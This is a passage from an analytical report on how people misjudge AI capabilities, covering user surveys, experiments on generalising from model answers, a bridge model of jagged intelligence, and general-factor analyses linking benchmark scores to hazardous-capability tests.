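People's own reports of how much AI helps them have meanwhile become much more enthusiastic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents put the increase in the value of their work lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as a researcher's interactive dashboard that is quick to build but adds little to the project.

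There are reasons to doubt these answers. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that knowing about the 2025 trial made their estimates more realistic, though it may have made them too cautious.

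Some of the enthusiasm may be justified. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of researchers there. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the result. If Kwa is right, anyone who still relies on the 2025 trial will underestimate how much AI can help researchers at such a company.

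### Seconds saved on simple tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) found the same kind of overestimate on much smaller tasks. Its three experiments had 2,691 participants in total, who were not chosen for any professional skill. Each of the 24 tasks took less than five minutes, and some, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, took far less.

In one experiment, some participants did tasks while others predicted how long the tasks would take. The predictors expected the tasks to take 99.0 seconds without a chatbot and 43.3 seconds with one, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The tasks actually took 93.7 seconds without the chatbot and 86.2 seconds with it, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. On the easier half of the tasks, people who used the chatbot were 10 seconds slower.

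People judged their own speed well, so nearly all of the error came from their expectations of the chatbot. They more likely overlooked the effort of using it than overrated its ability to add two numbers, since those who did the tasks with it spent an average of 48.7 seconds on the prompt alone. Because different people made the predictions and did the tasks, the comparison shows that the group was wrong on average, but not which individuals were.

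Yu and colleagues also tested whether experience corrects the mistake. They had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two without, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on another two easy tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more likely to believe it was faster. The experiment covered a single session, so longer practice might have a different effect, but the developers in METR's study still had the wrong impression after many hours of work.

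### The bridge

The consultants needed to know that GPT-4 was likely to fail on the case in front of them, and better information about its overall quality would not necessarily have helped. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) explains the difference by comparing an AI model's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are the questions the model can answer correctly. Between them, it has to infer answers from the pylons on either side, and those answers become less reliable as the gap widens, just as a longer span sags more.

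Suppose spans of 2 metres and 8 metres alternate. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends only 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

If a span of up to 6 metres is acceptable, the bridge looks safe by the engineer's average but unsafe by the traveller's. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also affects people waiting for buses, because someone who turns up at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap than a short one.

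In the mathematical version, tasks lie along a line, and similar tasks have similar answers. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length L, the model's expected squared error is

σ² = d(L − d) / L

The error is zero at the ends of the gap, where the answer is known, rises to L/4 in the middle, and averages L/6 over the whole gap. Gans sets the value of using the AI at 1 − σ²/q, where q is the user's tolerance for error, and the value of not using it at zero.

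The limit of 6 metres corresponds to q = 1. The average error is then 2/6, or 0.33, on a short span and 8/6, or 1.33, on a long one, so using the AI is worth 0.67 on short spans and −0.33 on long ones. A user who relies on it for every span gets an average of 0.2 × 0.67 − 0.8 × 0.33, or about −0.13, which is worse than not using it. A user who can tell the spans apart and relies on it only for the short ones gets 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.13, so the same AI is worth having only for someone who knows where its errors lie.

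Making the model better does not remove the problem. With twice as many pylons, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres. The traveller's average falls to 3.4 metres, which is within the limit, but 80% of the journey is still on the longer spans. Gans offers this as a reason surprising failures persist even as benchmark scores improve. The difference between the spans has halved, but one is still four times as long as the other, so whether the new bridge is less jagged depends on the measure.

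The gap between 5 and 6.8 metres depends on two assumptions. The first is that the test counts every span equally. If its questions were a fair sample of what users ask, it would also give 6.8. The second is that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Developers have good commercial reasons to build pylons where the traffic is heaviest. If they do, users would spend less time on long spans than the example suggests. Gans points out that results depend on where a test's questions come from, and he leaves uneven coverage to an extension of the model.

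The advantage of knowing where the errors are does not depend on either assumption. A traveller who correctly learns that the average is 6.8 metres still doesn't know which spans to avoid. People can in principle learn where an AI makes errors by using it, but Gans shows that this learning is slow when there are many kinds of task and reliability changes sharply between them.

### From ordinary work to dangerous abilities

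None of these studies measured a hazardous ability. The two main experiments used GPT-4 as of April 2023 and the Claude models of early 2025, which are several generations behind current models. Current models might well solve the brand case. The percentages are therefore of little use for estimating how far someone would misjudge a current model's ability to break into computer networks.

Knowing a field well does not by itself tell a person what AI can do in it, and this probably holds for dangerous capabilities too. The consultants worked on the kind of problem that BCG uses to select its staff, and the developers worked on code they had known for years. A virologist or security specialist who has tried a model on their own work is in a similar position. They may have less evidence, because a developer finds out whether the code works, while nobody should carry out a dangerous plan to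 test the model's advice.

The direction of the error is much less certain to carry over. People in these experiments mostly overestimated AI, but the researchers had designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would fail, and Yu and colleagues chose tasks so simple that AI could save little time. An observer who judged a model by its average performance could just as easily underestimate a hazardous ability. This is because someone who wanted to cause harm and had found the model's strengths could, like Gans's better-informed user, get value from a model that is unreliable on average.

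Experienced developers in the METR trial misjudged AI's effect on their own working time by 39 percentage points. This suggests that an expert's impression that a model helped greatly with hazardous work, or didn't help at all, is weak evidence about uplift, the improvement over what people could do with the resources they already had. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that works without the model.

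## How people generalise from the answers they have seen

Anyone who uses a chatbot sees its answers to some questions and has to guess how it would do on others. The field experiments with consultants and developers showed that such guesses go wrong, but not how people make them. Four sets of experiments have studied this more directly by controlling which answers people see and comparing their beliefs about the model with what it can do.

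People seem to apply much of what they know about other people to AI. They expect a system that does well or badly on one task to do similarly on others, and they expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for AI. Both habits tend to make observers underestimate a model that has an unusual strength they have never seen. The measured effects are mostly modest, and the most recent experiment did not find the effect it tested for. None of the four studies included questions about hazardous abilities, so applying the results to hacking or dangerous pathogens is an inference.

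### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe these guesses with what they call the human generalisation function:

b(x | x′, f)

A person first gives probability b(x | f) to model f answering question x correctly. The person then sees how f answered a different question, x′, and gives a new probability for x. The difference between the two probabilities is how much the answer to x′ changed the person's belief.

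To measure how people generalise, the researchers ran an online survey. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered school and university subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 judgements.

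When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs didn't change people's beliefs. For example, people might expect a model that can answer college physics questions to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and mostly used those in later rounds. Because of this selection, the full dataset shows what people generalise from, but not how often they generalise.

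Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a wrong answer to one would change someone's belief about the other, compared with 32% for a correct answer. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to affect beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. One participant explained a judgement by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

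A smaller survey used chemistry and logic questions to compare guesses about models with guesses about people. Participants knew that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which. Their guesses about people were more accurate. When they felt confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a person. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the comparison is rough.

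Most users' questions are about as unrelated to breaking into computer networks as Japanese literature is to physics. Ordinary answers would therefore barely change their estimate of a model's hacking ability, whether it started too high or too low. However, the survey showed people only one answer at a time, and months of use could change their estimate more.

### A better model that people use worse

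A model can improve and still produce worse results if people misjudge where it is reliable. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. The second also answers questions about multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second is good at all mathematics.

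Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind (a number added here for illustration). The user gives the first model only the ten arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The user gives the second model all 30 questions, and it answers 20 correctly and ten incorrectly. The second model gives twice as many correct answers, but a third of its answers are wrong, so whether the user is worse off with it depends on how much harm a mistake does. If each correct answer adds 1 to the user's total benefit and each wrong one subtracts c, the total is 10 with the first model and 20 − 10c with the second, so the second is the worse choice if c is greater than 1.

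To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers gave eight of them questions from the survey and scored how well people's beliefs matched the results:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is a person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. Someone with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. These are the results for four of the eight models:

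| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% and 90% thresholds but lowest at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest. The paper concludes that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them.

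But the reversal is small. GPT-4 led Alpaca by 0.103 at the 50% threshold and trailed it by 0.013 at 99%, where nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong. On those questions, the estimated confidence in a right answer averaged a little over 60% for both models. The beliefs in this test also came from BERT's predictions rather than directly from people, and the test used only 500 pairs of questions. On a second measure in the paper, GPT-4 still did best at the 95% threshold and came last only at 99%.

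Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a similar result from a mathematical model of a worker who shares projects with an AI. The worker has limited time and must choose between doing each project carefully and completing more projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less time on each project and gets more done. A worker who overrates it spends too little time on each project, and over a certain range a larger AI then lowers total output. A worker who underrates it spends too long on each project, so output rises more slowly as the AI improves. The paper does not test these results on real workers.

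Both papers treat overconfidence as the worse mistake, which makes sense for a business or a doctor. For someone judging danger, it is worse to doubt an ability that the model does have. The calculus example could also lead to this mistake, because a user who happened to start with single-variable calculus would see the second model fail, conclude that it could not do anything harder, and miss its strongest ability.

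### One ability or several

How much a failure in one area should lower expectations in another depends on how closely the two abilities go together. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, studied what people assume about this. In January 2023, they had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then saw both real scores.

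Participants expected more of AI partners than of human partners, even though the researchers had chosen AI systems whose scores on each topic were similar to the humans' scores. Participants who never saw the real scores thought an AI partner would get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, compared with 0.8 more for a human partner. Even after feedback on all 16 sets, participants rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

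To find out what abilities people thought their partner had, Kelly and colleagues adapted item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a test. In its simplest form, performance depends on the gap between the two:

θ = a − d

Here a is the student's ability, d is the difficulty of the questions, and a higher θ means a higher expected score. Nobody can observe a or d directly, but if many students take many tests, a computer can find the values that best explain all the scores. For example, someone who does well on tests that most people fail must have a high a. Kelly and colleagues replaced the real scores with the scores participants expected their partners to get, so the calculation gave the ability each participant believed their partner had.

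They compared two versions of the calculation. One gave the partner a single general ability, and the other gave it a separate ability for each topic and estimated how strongly the four abilities were correlated. The second version better predicted participants' estimates for the last four sets. People therefore noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others. But they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even though the real scores of AI and human partners varied across topics in almost the same way.

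Participants whose AI partner had low scores showed this effect. After the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though on average they had already been underestimating the AI at mathematics and video games. In the last round, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated its best topics and overrated its worst.

This makes estimates of a peak too low, even though these participants had seen the AI's scores on its best topics. An observer who has seen no results from a peak has even less reason to adjust. Overestimating the correlation between abilities also makes a hidden peak seem much less likely than it is. Suppose a model is exactly average at everything an observer has seen. If the true correlation is 0.3 and abilities follow a bell curve (both assumed for illustration), the chance that its hacking ability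 is more than two standard deviations above average is about 1.8%. An observer who believes the correlation is 0.9 would put that chance at about two in a million.

The experiment used trivia questions, language models from before 2023, and participants who were not experts. People who have since used chatbots for years may expect more uneven performance than those participants did.

### Human difficulty applied to AI

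People also use their sense of what is difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They describe it with a formula for how difficult a person thinks a task is for an AI:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person judges the AI's difficulties correctly. If λ is 1, the person assumes they are the same as ours.

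To test this, they needed tasks on which the two differ, so they collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, so a question's difficulty for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

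Participants nevertheless relied on how hard a question is for people when predicting whether ChatGPT would answer it correctly. The researchers paid 911 people for accurate predictions about ChatGPT and 222 for accurate predictions about a randomly chosen person. When the share of people failing a question rose by 10 percentage points, the predicted chance of success fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the questions people found easiest and 65% on those they found hardest, but its success rate was about 80% on both.

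A simple example shows why failures on easy questions seem so revealing. Suppose a strong student answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, and a weak student answers 50% and 10%. The weak student is five times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy question (50% against 10%), but only 1.8 times as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 50%). Failing an easy question is therefore the better sign of a weak student, and answering a hard question correctly is the better sign of a strong one. This reasoning is sound for students but wrong for a system that fails a fifth of the questions at every level, because a failure on an easy question then reveals no more than a failure on a hard one.

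Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by asking participants to predict ChatGPT's performance on a hard question, showing them how it did on another question, and letting them revise the prediction. The size of the revision depended on how difficult people found the second question. Their estimates imply that seeing ChatGPT fail an easy question lowered the prediction by about 5 percentage points more than seeing it fail a hard one. Seeing it succeed on a hard question raised the prediction by about 13 points more than seeing it succeed on an easy one.

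Someone is in a similar position when they see a model fail the car-wash question and then judge whether it could do something that few people can. Their estimate would fall too much, though a 5-point drop is far from a complete dismissal. The same habit can also lead someone who sees an impressive result to expect too much of the model on everyday steps.

Experience can correct both errors if people see results from both kinds of task. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems one at a time to an AI or a person and saw whether their choice succeeded. The AI got 66% of both the easy and the hard problems right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for hard problems. When the researchers gave the AI a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, 55% of participants found this policy and 34% used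 the AI for everything. When they presented it as a "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% used the AI for everything. In an earlier run with 309 people, the "black box" group was also less likely to use the AI for everything, but the researchers did not find that it was more likely to reach the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that run misjudged which problems people found hard.

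A field experiment with 905 parents and parents-to-be tested whether odd mistakes reduce trust in an AI more than understandable ones do. It used real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children from a library of answers checked by people. Dewey sometimes gives a good answer to the wrong question. Asked which car seat brand to buy, for example, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or discuss brands of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be more likely to make the first.

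Every participant saw the same three good answers from the chatbot, Dewey, followed by two mistakes that were either odd or understandable. The odd mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did. When offered a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen the odd mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen the understandable ones. Dewey's actual users rated most of its answers as very useful, so the odd mistakes led participants to underrate it.

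### An experiment that did not find the effect

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to see the same reaction in a setting closer to office work. They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complex ones with branches. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex.

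Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price, and only participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. A bid of $0.25 therefore suggests that someone expects to succeed about half the time.

More failures led to lower bids, with averages of $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams mattered little. Bids averaged $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.161).

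This is weaker evidence against human projection than it first appears. Before rounding, the gap between the bids was about 1 cent, with a standard error of about 1 cent. A drop of 5 percentage points in the expected chance of success, like the one implied by Dreyfuss and Raux's results, would lower the value of a $0.50 prize by only 2.5 cents. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 cents, but it could have missed a difference of about 2.5 cents.

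The designs also differ in a way that could remove the effect altogether. In the parenting experiment, everyone saw the same successes, and only the failures varied. In the diagram experiment, people who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. In the earlier example of two students, a wrong answer to an easy question is five times as likely to come from the weak student, but a correct answer to a hard question is five times as likely to come from the strong one, so the two results cancel out. A correct easy answer and a wrong hard one also cancel out. An observer who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool could therefore end up with the same overall opinion of it in both groups.

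Anthis and colleagues offer other explanations. The failures followed a clear pattern, and people may not mind unusual weaknesses they can recognise, just as they trust a calculator that cannot hold a conversation. Bids may also be a poor measure of belief, since failures on easy diagrams did more to lower participants' ratings of how useful they expected AI to be (p = 0.036). Familiarity with AI might matter too. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five failures bid significantly less when the failures were on easy diagrams. But this result comes from an unplanned follow-up analysis, so it needs to be tested again.

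The diagram experiment doesn't clearly show whether people overestimate or underestimate a system's strongest abilities when they haven't seen them, because its participants saw the tool's results on the hardest tasks. Someone who has watched a model make silly mistakes but has never seen it attack a computer network is more like the participants who saw only a failure on an easy task, and those participants lowered their expectations too far.

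### Free chatbots and coding agents

In all these experiments, people judged the system whose answers they had seen, but outside the laboratory they often judge systems whose answers they haven't seen. Andrej Karpathy observed in April 2026 that people who use free chatbots and people who use the strongest coding agents have seen different systems. Both groups say they are talking about "AI", and each may be describing its own experience accurately.

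In the notation of Vafa and colleagues, the person then sees one model's answer to x′ and forms a belief about how a different model will answer x. A free chatbot's failure on the car-wash question is some evidence about that chatbot, but much weaker evidence about an agent that can spend hours on a problem, run code and check the results. Someone who treats the two as one system will probably underestimate the agent. A programmer who has only used the agent could make the opposite mistake and trust a free chatbot with work it will get wrong.

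Karpathy's remark is one person's observation, so it doesn't show how many people make this mistake or how far off they are. It is still directly relevant to hazardous abilities, because he lists hacking among the strengths of the best coding systems. Someone who has used only a free chatbot has never tried those systems and so hasn't seen that ability.

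## How well overall ability predicts hazardous ability

A system's overall score often gives quite a good estimate of its hacking ability, even for people who have never seen it attack a computer network. Models that do well on ordinary tests also tend to do well on tests of hazardous knowledge, and the correlation is strong when the comparison includes both weak and strong models. But an estimate that is right on average for each hazardous ability will be too low for the system's strongest one, and overall scores are much less useful for telling the leading models apart.

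### A general factor and a specific part

The simplest model splits each ability into two parts. A general factor, g, stands for whatever raises a system's scores in every domain. Each domain also has a specific part, s, that affects only that domain. If we measure everything in standard deviations from the average system, ability in domain i is

hᵢ = r·g + √(1 − r²)·sᵢ

Here r is the loading, the correlation between the general factor g and ability in that domain. The best estimate of each ability from g alone is r × g. This estimate misses the specific part of the ability, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Even when r is 0.9, that standard deviation is 0.436, so g leaves a good deal unexplained. When r is 0.7, it is 0.714.

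Suppose there are ten hazardous domains and their specific parts are independent. In any domain we pick beforehand, the estimate's errors average zero. But the system's strongest domain is the one where the specific part is highest, and the largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The strongest ability should therefore exceed its estimate by 1.54 × 0.436, or about 0.67 standard deviations, when r is 0.9, and by 1.54 × 0.714, or about 1.10, when r is 0.7.

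Take a system whose general factor is two standard deviations above average, and suppose that a developer would require extra safeguards for any hazardous ability above 2.5:

| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for every domain | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Expected level of the strongest domain | 2.47 | 2.50 |
| Expected level of the weakest domain | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| Chance that a given domain is above 2.5 | 5% | 6% |
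| Chance that at least one domain is above 2.5 | 43% | 47% |

An assessor who judged each domain separately would correctly find it very unlikely to pass the limit, but the chance that at least one domain does is close to a half. The strongest ability is about equally high in both columns. A weaker link to overall ability lowers the estimate without making the system's strongest ability less dangerous.

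The gap between the highest ability and its estimate grows with the number of systems and domains considered. Across ten equally capable systems with ten domains each, the highest of the hundred abilities should exceed its estimate by about 1.09 standard deviations when r is 0.9 and 1.79 when r is 0.7.

These figures assume that abilities follow a bell curve, that every domain has the same loading, that the overall score measures g without error, and that the specific parts are independent. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because finding software flaws and breaking into networks probably draw on some of the same skills, so a system unusually good at one may well be unusually good at the other. If the specific parts were correlated with one another at 0.5, the expected excess for one system would fall to 0.47 when r is 0.9 and 0.78 when r is 0.7.

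Other departures from the model would widen the gap. Extreme strengths may be more common than a bell curve allows. If developers' heavy training on programming improves hacking more than it improves other abilities, an estimate based on the overall score will be too low for hacking even on average. The model also doesn't measure harm, and half a standard deviation could affect harm greatly in one domain but not at all in another.

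### Evidence for a general factor

To estimate r, researchers compare AI models' scores on the same set of tests. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. This first component would account for 100% of the variance if all the tests measured the same thing, but little more than 10% with ten unrelated tests and many models. The share of variance equals the average of the squared loadings, so a share of 81% corresponds to a typical loading of 0.9, and 49% to 0.7.

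Early studies disagreed about how many factors there were. Ryan Burnell and colleagues published one of the first, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), once there were enough capable models to compare. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they used 29 models and found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which correlated only moderately with one another. Ilić and Gignac later studied 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, along with a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

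*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that a few components captured most of the variation in test scores among publicly available models. The first was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. The later components show that models can still differ in what they are good at when one general factor dominates.

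Two other analyses also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance.

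The lowest figure comes from a more varied set of tests. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Few models have taken every test, so Epoch AI filled in the many missing scores with estimates from similar cases.

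The general-factor model turns each share into a typical loading and into an expected excess for the strongest of ten domains:

| Analysis | Share of variance | Typical loading | Expected excess of the strongest of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | 90% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | 77% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 75% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
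| Ilić and Gignac | 66% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Epoch AI | about 50% | 0.71 | 1.09 |

The last column is only a rough guide. Each row uses the spread among its own study's models as the unit, and the studies covered different models. The tests also measured ordinary abilities, so using their loadings for hazardous domains assumes that skill at hacking or virology follows general ability about as closely as skill at school mathematics does.

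A model's overall ability does not always predict how it will do on a new test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports results for up to ten models on three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' average score on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But for one version of the tests, a set of multiple-choice picture puzzles, the correlation was only 0.09. That figure is very imprecise because there were so few models, but anyone who looked only at the average would have had no reason to check for it.

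### What is left after the first component

Epoch AI also examined the second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest scorers were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks this pattern arose because Anthropic chose to concentrate on coding agents.

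The post describes two possible worlds that could produce such a strong first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work to improve, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

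In the deep world, the correlation between overall and hazardous ability should hold as models improve, because one ability drives both. In the contingent world, it holds only while developers keep improving everything together. A company that trained a model heavily on attacking networks, and on little else, could produce a dangerous system with a mediocre overall score. If no earlier developer had tried this, no one could predict the danger from the past correlation.

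Epoch AI suggests testing the two accounts by checking whether scores on an unusual task that models have not trained on still correlate with general ability. Outsiders cannot see the training data, so they would struggle to tell which tasks qualify.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The most direct evidence on hazardous domains comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety actually measure general ability. The researchers computed a general score for 26 chat models from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then compared the models' ranks on that score with their ranks on other tests. These included the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

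The correlation between general ability and correct answers was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a correct answer as a worse safety score. More capable models knew considerably more about all three subjects. In the general-factor model, correlations of this size would mean that the specific parts had standard deviations between 0.48 and 0.59.

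In the same study, general ability had a correlation of 0.621 with rank in users' votes on the Arena leaderboard and 0.860 with cybersecurity knowledge. If general ability is the only link between the votes and cybersecurity knowledge, the two would have a correlation of about 0.53 (0.621 × 0.860). By this rough estimate, popularity in ordinary use is a much weaker guide to hazardous knowledge than a broad set of tests.

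These correlations are for knowledge, and someone can know a lot about cybersecurity without being able to break into a computer system. The models tested are also more than two years old now, and ranged from the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its time.

Newer studies with a wide range of risk tests mostly measure something other than hazardous ability. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on nine tests, and no model came first on more than two. But the scores are rates of safe behaviour, which a model can raise by refusing to answer. Kimi-K2-Thinking had a safety rate of 93% on WMDP, where each question has four options. If the safety rate is the share of questions that a model did not answer correctly, Kimi-K2-Thinking got about 7% right, whereas guessing would get about 25%. It had probably declined to answer, so the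 score is weak evidence of what it knows.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much such results can depend on which models are tested. Among its original 21 models, the correlation between capability and its measure of misaligned behaviour was −0.45. Among 19 newer models it was 0.07, but the samples were too small to establish that the relationship had changed. This study also measured how models behave, so its results cannot be applied to what models are able to do.

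### Why the leading models are harder to tell apart

Differences in release date raise the correlations between AI benchmarks. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test, so a study that includes both will find high correlations even between tests that have little else in common. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones read better because older children are both taller and better at reading, but height barely helps predict who reads well in a class of ten-year-olds.

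Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Some of these benchmarks cover a very wide range of models. For example, METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI notes that this wide range helps explain why correlations are high even on tests where current models differ.

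The general-factor model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the leading models' general abilities are spread over only a fraction k of the range among all models, while their specific parts vary as much as before. The correlation among the leading models is then

r′ = k·r / √(k²r² + 1 − r²)

If k is one third, a value chosen for illustration, a correlation of 0.9 among all models falls to 0.57 among the leading ones, and a correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.31. When r is 0.9 and we pick two models at random from the full range, the one with more general ability is also better in a given hazardous domain about 86% of the time. For two leading models, the figure is 69%. When r is 0.7, the figures are 75% for the full range and 60% for leading models, which is not much better than chance.

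The estimate for a single model is as accurate as before, with the same error standard deviation of 0.436 or 0.714, but that error is now large compared with the differences between the models. Overall scores can still show that a current leading model knows far more about hacking than one from 2020, but they are a poor way to decide which of this year's models needs the strictest safeguards.

Krakauer's results are consistent with this. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the five tests. When he removed that trend, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. So newer models being better at everything only partly explains the general factor.

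Krakauer also analysed the models period by period, using four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the next six months. Among four later models, it accounted for only 64%, and the average correlation between tests was 0.43. He links the fall to models trained to reason at length, which improved more on hard problems than on tests of recall.

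The last figure is weak evidence, as Krakauer accepts, because four tests from four models are too few to establish a pattern. The best models also got close to full marks on some of these tests, and when scores are that close together, small chance differences can decide the ranking and weaken the correlation. His data end in December 2025, so they don't show whether the abilities of the newest models have moved further apart.

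### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a dispute over one model tested how much overall ability matters in one hazardous domain. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a group of organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

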